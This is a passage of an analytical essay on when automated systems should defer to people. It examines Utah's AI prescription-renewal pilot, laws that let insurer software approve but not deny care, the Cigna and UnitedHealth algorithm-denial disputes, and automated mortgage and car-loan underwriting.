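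Some of those disputes were probably ordinary differences of opinion between doctors. But the second review could only raise the score, because the 91% of recommendations that the first physician approved were not reviewed again. If a second physician had objected to 5% of those, both doctors would have approved only 86% of the AI's recommendations. The AI was counted as right if either doctor approved, whereas in breast screening a scan goes to discussion if even one reader is suspicious. Neither doctor approved 3% of the recommendations, or about 2 in every 100 requests.

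A third figure, 99.2%, has little to do with renewals. The company says its system matches clinicians' decisions at that rate (Fortune, 2026). According to its proposal to the state, the figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time and its leading diagnosis agreed 81% of the time. Neither rate measures whether an AI hands over a renewal when it should.

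Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later data, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published on 22 October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or 26% at most. This is far below the 72% of the time that the AI recommends renewal, most likely because the 72% covers only requests that reached a clinical decision and many others stopped earlier, perhaps because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up during the identity check. Without a breakdown of the other 1,700 or so requests, nobody can tell how much work the AI would save doctors once they stopped checking everything.

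Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety on 13 renewals, or roughly 2% if doctors reviewed about 600. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but in phase one a doctor checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so that record reflects the doctors' work as well as the AI's.

In phase three, doctors would have to catch such cases in the monthly sample. At the pace of January to September, the AI would complete about 65 renewals a month and doctors would check three to seven of them. If 2% of renewals had a safety problem, doctors would find one about every 7 to 14 months. The quarterly analysis wouldn't help, because it covers escalated cases, which a doctor has already seen. A fixed percentage is a poor rule for a small service, where a doctor could check all 65 renewals in only a few hours a month.

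### When escalations use up the fee

At an escalation rate of 28%, the $4 fee covers the doctors if each escalated request costs no more than $14.29, which pays for about seven minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour. The table shows the cost per request at other prices. The last row uses $39, Doctronic's price for an ordinary video visit.

| Cost of one escalated request | All escalations | Needless ones | Appropriate ones |
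|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.80 | $0.87 | $1.93 |
| $20 | $5.60 | $1.74 | $3.86 |
| $30 | $8.40 | $2.60 | $5.80 |
| $39 | $10.92 | $3.39 | $7.53 |

At $20, escalations cost more than the fee, but eliminating the needless ones would bring the cost just below it. At $30, even an AI that never escalated needlessly would lose money. The finances are actually worse than this, because the $4 covers identity checks and retrieving medical records, the company told Medical Economics, which leaves nothing for doctors. The agreement doesn't mention a renewal fee, and it commits the company to providing identity checks free to patients. The sampling in phase three would add only 4 to 7 reviews per 100 requests, so escalations would remain the main expense.

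It isn't clear that the arrangement saves doctors' time either. The Office describes ordinary renewals as a queue that a covering clinician works through, often with limited review of each patient. If an ordinary review takes two minutes and an escalated request takes ten, 100 requests would take 200 minutes in the ordinary queue, while the 28 that the AI escalates would take 280. This comparison isn't a fair measure of value, because the ordinary queue would also produce some calls to patients, and many of the escalated patients needed a doctor's attention. Still, as with recalls in breast screening, the extra work can cancel out the time saved.

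Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. A looser threshold will also let through some requests that did need a doctor. Avoiding ten escalations at $20 each saves $200. If one of those ten patients needed a doctor, the change saves money overall only when that mistake costs less than $200 on average. That may well be true of an antihistamine but clearly isn't true of a blood thinner, so it would make more sense to set a separate threshold for each drug than to loosen the threshold for all of them.

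### What the AI can't see

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August 2026. They note that public documents don't show that the AI can see patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic.

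Metformin, a common diabetes drug on the list, can become dangerous if the kidneys fail, and early kidney disease often has no symptoms. Suppose 1,000 patients on metformin all give the same reassuring answers, but 20 of them have lost kidney function without knowing it. Without blood results, an AI can't tell which patients those are, so it would assign each a 2% risk and either renew every prescription or escalate every case. Escalating them all would cost $20,000 at $20 each, and the doctors would still have to order blood tests. With the results on file, the AI could escalate only the 20 affected patients, for $400.

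The 20 cases look routine because the fact that makes them dangerous is missing. They don't seem ambiguous or unfamiliar, which are the usual reasons for a machine to decline. Neither a more capable model nor calibration would solve this. An AI that was 98% confident about each of the 1,000 patients would be perfectly calibrated and still miss all 20.

The agreement rates can't establish whether the AI defers when it should. The reviewing physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if that information seemed complete but wasn't, the doctor and the AI could agree and both be wrong. The cases in which the first physician asked for more information suggest, at most, how often a doctor notices that something is missing.

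The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had already responded to earlier critics on this point in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. The Office accepts that a full health record is much more informative than a list of dispensed drugs. The record could show kidney and liver tests, falling blood pressure, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

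But the Office argues that the usual alternatives often lack the full record too. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill, usually for up to 30 days, using only the pharmacy's own records. Requiring full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than these services and exclude some of the patients the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

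This is an argument about h in the cost rule: the human alternative is worse than critics assume, and some patients would otherwise get no renewal at all. The Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a pharmacist may know them. It also acknowledges that missing test results matter most in long-term treatment, which is all the pilot covers.

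As a compromise, the Office requires Doctronic to recommend retrieving a patient's health record or offer a free telehealth appointment on the patient's first or second visit. The patient can refuse both, and the company then records the reason. The Office considered compulsory records unnecessary, partly because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

This is the weakest part of its case. The list includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic points out that patients need blood tests to use either safely. The memorandum itself calls for a blood test within 30 days of a patient's first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. For three blood thinners, it proposes asking patients about bleeding, recent surgery and new painkillers, and referring any "yes" to a doctor. Patients on these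 drugs would also need current test results on file, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review every six months after that. The Office wanted flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the state has since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats and several others.

These proposals point to a better answer than the compromise on records, which is to escalate a request when a relevant test result is missing. For example, a request for metformin should go to a doctor if the system has no kidney test result from the past year. The state could extend that approach to every drug whose safety depends on a test, without applying it to antihistamines and eye drops. This would mean more escalations, at least until patients connected their records, and the $4 fee doesn't cover the cost of the current number.

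The access argument also needs evidence that patients take their medicines more reliably. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its public page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

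When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain to a licensing board and sue the doctor, who carries malpractice insurance. Fortune reports that Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. The agreement doesn't require such a policy. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says the courts haven't settled who is liable for errors like these, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case.

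The state's waiver changes who can face discipline. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing. The Division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on them, provided the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. A doctor who takes an escalated video visit does have contact, and so doesn't get this protection. Escalation therefore brings in a second opinion and also puts the case in the charge of a doctor who could lose their licence over it.

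Under the agreement, patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the Office and the Division. But the company is exempt from the usual requirement that telehealth services keep medical records and provide them to patients. It must log every step of the AI's decisions, so the evidence should exist, though a patient may find it hard to get.

Doctronic's terms of service were a bigger obstacle. When the Office reviewed them for its May memorandum, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and removing the other two for renewals. In August,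 Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration.

A malpractice policy covers only what the client owes, so it is worth little to an injured patient if the client has contracted out of owing anything. The liability cap also gives the company less reason to be cautious. If a doctor's review costs $20 and an error costs the company at most $200, the cost rule favours letting the AI decide even when its risk of error is up to 10 percentage points higher than a doctor's. If the same error costs $100,000, the AI's risk can be only 0.02 points higher. Doctronic would also lose customers, and probably the pilot, after a serious injury, so its real exposure is well above $200. Still, the terms encourage fewer escalations, and the state is right to want them removed. Some makers of eye-screening AI accept liability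 for its diagnoses by contract, which encourages more escalations.

### The medical board, the FDA and the next pilots

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who renew without one can spend months or years on outdated treatment.

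The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying that several medical professionals had vetted the design before launch and that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every refill decision. That was a good defence of phase one, but the pilot is meant to move beyond it. In phase two, the pharmacy receives the renewal before the doctor sees it. At the rates in the May data, 6 or 7 of every 100 requests would then produce a prescription the reviewing doctor would have held back to ask a question.

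The two sides have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that in July the five people overseeing the programme were all AI specialists and none was a doctor. The company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. By November, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing its results for the state.

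Utah can waive only its own laws, and the agreement leaves Doctronic to obtain any federal permission it needs. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The first eye-screening AI went through an independently graded trial before the FDA authorised it, whereas Doctronic began treating patients before its results were graded, and its own physicians did the grading. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in the same article, wants AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for licensing doctors, though he doesn't oppose it.

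The state has also approved more pilots, including one that allows Legion Health to renew some psychiatric drugs. In October 2026, Utah added pilots for further prescription refills, pelvic floor therapy plans and first prescriptions of acne treatments (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's programme (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

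Mello had warned that approval of one limited use of AI tends to lead quickly to broader ones. The acne pilot fits that pattern, since Doctronic's agreement had ruled out new prescriptions. But KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every acne case, so for now the AI drafts prescriptions and a doctor decides whether to approve them. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. They could check a random sample of the AI's decisions against full medical records to see how often the AI and its reviewing doctors missed the same fact.

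## Health insurance approvals: laws that let a machine say yes but not no

When an AI mishandles a prescription renewal, the patient suffers whichever way it errs, but in health insurance the two kinds of error harm different people. American insurers require doctors to get permission before giving certain treatments, a process called prior authorisation. The insurer checks whether its plan covers the treatment and whether the patient medically needs it. If it wrongly approves a request, it pays for care it didn't have to cover, whereas a wrong denial leaves the patient to pay the bill or go without treatment.

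Many large employers fund their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, so the employer pays for a wrong approval. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that six employers accuse UnitedHealth of improperly approving claims in such plans. Whether the employer or the insurer funds the care, the company making the decision doesn't bear the patient's loss. A wrong denial costs the insurer little unless the patient appeals, sues or leaves, so under the cost rule the insurer would automate far too many denials if nobody stopped it.

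### A threshold on one side only

Some American laws forbid automatic denials. The machine may approve a request alone, but it must defer to a clinician on every request it would deny, however high its confidence. Whether it defers therefore depends on which answer it gives as well as on how likely that answer is to be wrong.

California's SB 1120, signed in September 2024, is the best-known example. *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve a request, but only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny or modify one on grounds of medical necessity. *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, adds that AI may not deny, delay or modify care on its own, and that its output must rely on the patient's own clinical details instead of general datasets.

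DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) describes the law more strictly, as reserving every determination of medical necessity for a clinician, which, read literally, would rule out automatic approvals too. But the bill treats approvals and denials separately, which supports the narrower reading. Illinois has also passed a law on how insurers may use automated tools to judge medical necessity, according to Reed Smith, another law firm.

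The requirement that a person make the denial is older than these laws. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. SB 1120 makes explicit that software can't take the doctor's place.

### Medicare's version

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began a six-year test called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the test covers New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and each state has one technology vendor. The first year includes 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud.

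A doctor can request authorisation before treating the patient, or treat first and have the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays. According to CorroHealth (2025), a company that advises hospitals, AI can only approve advance requests, and a doctor decides every denial. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* is slightly less strict about who signs denials, requiring "an appropriately licensed WISeR clinician or WISeR clinical reviewer". When the doctor treats first, a clinician must review every claim, so AI can't approve those claims alone.

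The vendors employ these clinicians, and CMS pays the vendors for denials. CMS bases the payment for a denied request on the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, the vendor's percentage share and an adjustment for quality. The vendor earns nothing if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the denial, and CMS can take back money it has already paid.

These safeguards have gaps. DLA Piper (2026) points out that a doctor can appeal only after performing the service and billing for it. If the doctor and patient give up on the treatment, no appeal can overturn the denial, and the vendor can keep its payment. Resubmission offers better protection because doctors can resubmit as often as they like and the vendor pays for each review.

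Low quality scores cut a vendor's payments by only 5–10%, according to CMS records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit. A vendor can make up a 10% cut with 11% more denials that stand, and a 5% cut with about 5% more. CMS also audits vendors and can remove one for poor performance, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the pay cut.

### WISeR's first months

The records EFF released show that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved, and CMS made it submit a plan to correct its performance. CMS says vendors should answer within 72 hours, but they missed that target on a significant number of requests, and one went unanswered for 83 days.

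The denial figures don't show how many denials were wrong. CMS chose services where it expected waste, so a high rate could reflect bad requests, bad decisions or both. The most helpful number would be how often doctors and patients get denials overturned. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for approval, denial and appeal rates in each state. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* quotes lawmakers complaining that CMS had not released comprehensive data.

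The evidence of delay is stronger because it comes from several sources. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* reports that early data from Washington state hospitals also suggest substantially longer waits. The hospitals have an interest in ending the programme, but the internal status reports among the CMS records suggest the same. For a patient in pain, a long deferral does some of the harm of a denial, even if the treatment is eventually approved.

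About a month before the launch, Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every advance request until the software was ready. A rule that restricts only denials allows this. The software would then decide 100% of requests without sorting them. Yet in March 2026 Ohio doctors were still complaining of long waits, some of them for the tracking number that goes with a decision. Medicare's claims system takes 24 to 36 hours to create that number even when everything works, so doctors still have to wait for an answer when the software approves a request instantly.

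The savings may also be modest at first. InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, a reprint of an analysis by the health-policy group KFF, finds that skin substitutes for treating wounds account for the vast majority of spending on the WISeR services. Spending on skin substitutes has grown largely because prices rose, and prior authorisation doesn't change prices.

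### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

WISeR's main protection is the clinician who reviews each denial. CMS says the clinician's job is to confirm that the request fails the coverage criteria, but its description sets no minimum time for the review. A dispute over the insurer Cigna suggests that such a requirement can offer little protection in practice.

Cigna's system, PxDx, is a simple matching program that compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. If the pair is on an approved list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors for denial. PxDx handles claims after treatment, so it isn't prior authorisation, but as in WISeR, the software can't issue a medical denial without a doctor.

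Internal documents that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum show that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor described the process as "click and submit" and said 50 claims took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

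Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said doctors could not reject claims without examining them. It added that the patients had already received their care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit that its members brought in California, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The members allege that the doctors rubber-stamped batches of denials.

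No court has settled which account is right. The judge dismissed the members' main claim for benefits because, by Cigna's summary, they could identify nothing in their plans that required payment or prohibited a system like PxDx. But according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) to proceed in 2025, citing Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed that the members apply by 29 October to represent everyone in their position, with arguments running into March 2027.

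### What a signature costs

Suppose a system marks 10,000 claims of $350 each for denial, but the plan should pay 1,000 of them. Doctors cost $120 an hour. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim catches 1% of the wrong denials, while a doctor who spends five minutes catches 80%. Neither overturns a correct denial. Of the patients whose claims are still wrongly denied, 5% appeal and win. Only the 1.2 seconds and the 5% expected to appeal come from Cigna's documents.

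The insurer's total cost in the table is the doctors' time plus the wrongly marked claims it ends up paying.

| | Doctors' time | Cost of that time | Wrong denials before appeal | Insurer's total cost | Bills left with patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine denies alone | None | None | 1,000 | $17,500 | $332,500 |
| Doctor signs | 3.3 hours | $400 | 990 | $21,225 | $329,175 |
| Doctor reviews the file | 833 hours | $100,000 | 200 | $383,500 | $66,500 |

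The signature costs 4 cents a claim and meets a rule that requires only a human sign-off, but it lowers patients' bills by just 1%, compared with 80% for a real review. The review costs the insurer about $362,000 more, and nearly three quarters of that is money the insurer already owed under the plan.

In this example, the review mainly moves bills from patients to the insurer that should have paid them. Cigna argues that patients who see in-network doctors generally shouldn't get a bill at all, in which case the doctor or laboratory loses the money. The stakes can be much higher when a denial comes before treatment, because the patient may never get the care.

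A cheap signature also changes which claims an insurer challenges. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim. The cost of a proper review thus protected patients with small bills. If a review costs $200, reviewing a $350 claim is worthwhile only if the chance that the plan doesn't cover it is above 57%. At $10 a review, that threshold drops to about 3%. At 4 cents, the insurer has almost no financial reason to pay a doubtful claim without reviewing it.

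In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and it went ahead. Some of those claims may well have been for unnecessary tests, but at a few hundred dollars each, ordinary reviews would have cost more than they saved.

Regulators may not accept such a signature. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that doctors who were rubber-stamping the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. But regulators need a way to detect rubber-stamping. They could set a minimum review time, though doctors can leave a file open without reading it, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that even attentive reviewers follow some wrong recommendations. A better test would be to slip in claims that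 the plan should clearly pay and count how many each doctor denies, since denying nearly all of them would show that the doctor's review adds nothing.

A second human review can fail too. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna used PxDx to deny his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had found a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

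### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns a subtler way that human review can become nominal. The tool predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it for members of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care.

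*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that the most quoted figures are allegations from that lawsuit. The plaintiffs say about 90% of challenged denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could have a much lower error rate than the 90% people often cite, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

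Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023 the plans denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. If the reversals were right, just under a tenth of all denials were proven wrong, and nobody knows how many of the 2.8 million unchallenged denials were also wrong. An insurer could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample, as a radiology service might do with unread scans.

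UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth unit that includes naviHealth, called it "a guide" for planning care, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues. The company says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

But a prediction can constrain a decision without formally making it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes internal documents, reported by the health news site STAT, that set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. Employees working to such a target could review every file carefully and still have little freedom to disagree with the algorithm. STAT's report is evidence of the target, but no court has found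 that the target caused wrongful denials.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors, but not the source code. She deferred the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

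Federal law has blocked several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, so state rules may offer limited protection to Medicare Advantage members. The surviving claims are based on the company's promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

That promise also lets the plaintiffs put a dollar value on the missing review. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, they argue that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the review process their premiums were meant to buy. If a court accepts this, the company could owe damages to members across the plan without anyone re-examining each denial. A nominal review would then cost the company far more than 4 cents. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs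 say it raised that defence too late.

The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to apply to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

### What automatic approvals can save

Insurers have a good argument for automating approvals. Cigna says PxDx pays routine claims quickly and leaves its doctors more time for complex ones. A ProPublica reporter confirmed to OPB, a public broadcaster, that the system approves matching claims automatically, but ProPublica could not establish what share of claims that was. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted that approval was the purpose, since Cigna had been paying all these claims before PxDx. Automatic approval saved doctors no time on tests like the nerve test, which Cigna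 already paid for without review.

The potential saving is larger in prior authorisation. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 50 million decisions in 2023 and approved about 94% of the requests. If a person spent five minutes on each approval, automating them all would save about 3.9 million hours a year. That is an upper limit, because software or junior staff may already handle many of the easy requests. A machine that approved everything would agree with about 94% of the plans' decisions, so overall accuracy is as poor a guide here as in breast screening. The machine has to identify requests the plan should approve without also approving most of the ones the plan should deny.

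Prior authorisation is meant to save money, and a machine that approves nearly everything will undo some of those savings. The notice announcing WISeR (Federal Register, 2025) cites evidence that earlier, narrower prior-authorisation programmes significantly reduced what Medicare paid for the services they covered.

With such a high approval rate, it may be simpler to stop requiring some doctors to ask for permission. Under WISeR, CMS may exempt a provider once vendors have approved at least 90% of its requests over a review period, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025). The exemption spares everyone the reviews that would have ended in approval, but nobody will catch the requests that a vendor might have denied, which could be up to one in ten. CMS's guide provides for re-evaluating exempt providers, which is sensible because a provider that knows nobody is checking may start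 to bill for more.

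## Mortgages and consumer loans: approve automatically or refer to an underwriter

Some health insurers use software that can approve care but by law cannot deny it. A similar arrangement arose in American mortgage lending in the 1990s without such a law. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies that Congress chartered to buy home loans from lenders, built software that either accepts a loan or refers it to an underwriter, the person who judges whether a borrower is likely to repay. The underwriter can still approve a referred loan, for example after the borrower explains a gap in employment.

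Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector in 1995, and Fannie Mae followed soon afterwards with Desktop Underwriter. Both estimate the risk of default from facts such as the borrower's credit history and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Underwriters had often rejected borrowers for one serious weakness, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), and the software applied more flexible standards. By 2002, about two thirds of American home mortgages went through one of these systems or a lender's own. The share decided without a person was probably lower, because the figure may include loans that the software referred to an underwriter.

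### What an accepted loan saved the lender

A lender that sells a mortgage to Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae guarantees that the loan meets the buyer's standards. If the borrower stops paying and the buyer finds that the loan did not meet those standards, the buyer can make the lender buy it back. Lenders faced less of this risk on loans that the buyer's software had accepted. The two companies asked for fewer documents on those loans and generally gave up the right to return one because the borrower had been a poor credit risk, since their own software had assessed the borrower's credit. The lender was still responsible for the accuracy of the data it entered.

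Suppose a buy-back costs a lender $50,000, and the lender has to buy back 1 in 200 manually underwritten loans because of poor credit judgement. That adds $250 to the expected cost of each manually underwritten loan, on top of the underwriter's time. A loan the software accepts avoids both. For that loan, the lender's L for a credit misjudgement in the cost rule falls to almost nothing, so the lender has little reason to overrule the software even when its own underwriter has doubts.

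Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae set the threshold and bear the cost of bad acceptances. They also earn money on good loans, so, unlike the makers of eye-screening AI, they have a reason to avoid needless referrals as well as bad acceptances. But the software also shows lenders cheaply which borrowers are safest, and a bank with enough money of its own can keep those loans and sell them the riskier ones.

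Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) describes a Fannie Mae study in which retail lenders reported saving about $1,300 per loan by using automated underwriting at the point of sale. Underwriting software may not account for all of the $1,300, because Fannie Mae had its own software to promote and credited the savings to lenders' wider use of technology. Credit Slips also lists faster decisions among the main benefits. The savings in money and time should both be much larger for accepted loans, since a referred loan still needs an underwriter.

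*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending: Good News for the Underserved* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) is the best-known comparison with manual underwriting. It found that Loan Prospector predicted default more accurately than underwriters did, which led to more approvals, especially for underserved applicants. A trade-press summary in Inside Mortgage Finance, *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants*, described the system as more predictive and less discriminatory than traditional processing.

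Better prediction can let a lender approve more applicants without raising its default rate. Suppose a lender tolerates a default rate of up to 2%. If its underwriters reach that limit after approving 600 of 1,000 applicants, a system that ranks applicants better might approve 750 before reaching it.

Two of the three researchers had a stake in the result. Gates, Waldron and Zorn gave Freddie Mac as their employer in a later paper on the same subject, *Automated Underwriting* (2003). The three researchers' comparison also can't show who should decide the loans that the software refers, because an underwriter could be worse than the software on average and still be better on those loans.

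### A car lender that assigned applications at random

The strongest evidence comparing human and machine underwriting comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest American car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. The lender sent each application to the machine or to a person with equal probability. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

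The table shows the results for all loans and for loans just below 125% of the car's value. Some of the default rates are calculated from the published differences.

| | Human underwriters | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability, all loans | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Default rate, all loans | about 23.5% | about 21.9% |
| Profitability, just below the 125% limit | 26.9% | 34.4% |
| Default within 36 months, just below the limit | about 21% | about 13% |

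Lenders bid for each loan that a dealer arranges. Above the 125% limit, this lender required a special exception and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers, so an underwriter who wanted to win the bid had a reason to favour risky borrowers just below the limit and offer them a low rate. The loans that underwriters approved just below the limit had riskier borrowers and lower rates, and they performed much worse than the machine's.

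People also did worse on complicated loans, those whose outcomes were hardest to predict. After adjusting for other loan features, the machine's profit advantage was 4.2 percentage points for borrowers with both low credit scores and high debts relative to income, and 1.8 points for everyone else. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* concludes that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but that people fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex.

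The hard loans were riskier for both the machine and the underwriters, but the underwriters' results got worse faster, so h rose more than p in the cost rule. This fits poorly with the usual idea of deferral, in which the machine takes the easy cases and people take the hard ones. A lender that referred its riskiest applications to these underwriters would have paid extra to have them handle the loans they handled worst.

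The experiment didn't test referral directly, though. The underwriters received an ordinary mix of applications, and they might have done better with fewer, harder ones and more time for each. Changing how the lender rewarded them might have fixed the problem at the 125% limit. The machine also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, which explains part of its higher profit. Higher rates lose some bids, and profit per loan doesn't count that lost business.

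Khoei asks why some lenders still rely mainly on people despite results like these. One possible reason is that people protect a lender against conditions absent from its model's training data. A model trained before 2020 had no examples of a pandemic that closed restaurants for months, but an underwriter could at least see that a waiter's past earnings had become a poor guide to future income.

### When a lender knows something the model doesn't

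*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment in which human judgement did help. It involved trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods to a business and lets it pay later. The 428 suppliers in the study subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose AI predicts whether each customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. (Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.) From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The others saw the recommendation as before. Neither group knew about the experiment.

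Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The improvement was concentrated in their dealings with private companies that had no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the others when dealing with listed companies or with private companies that had social media accounts.

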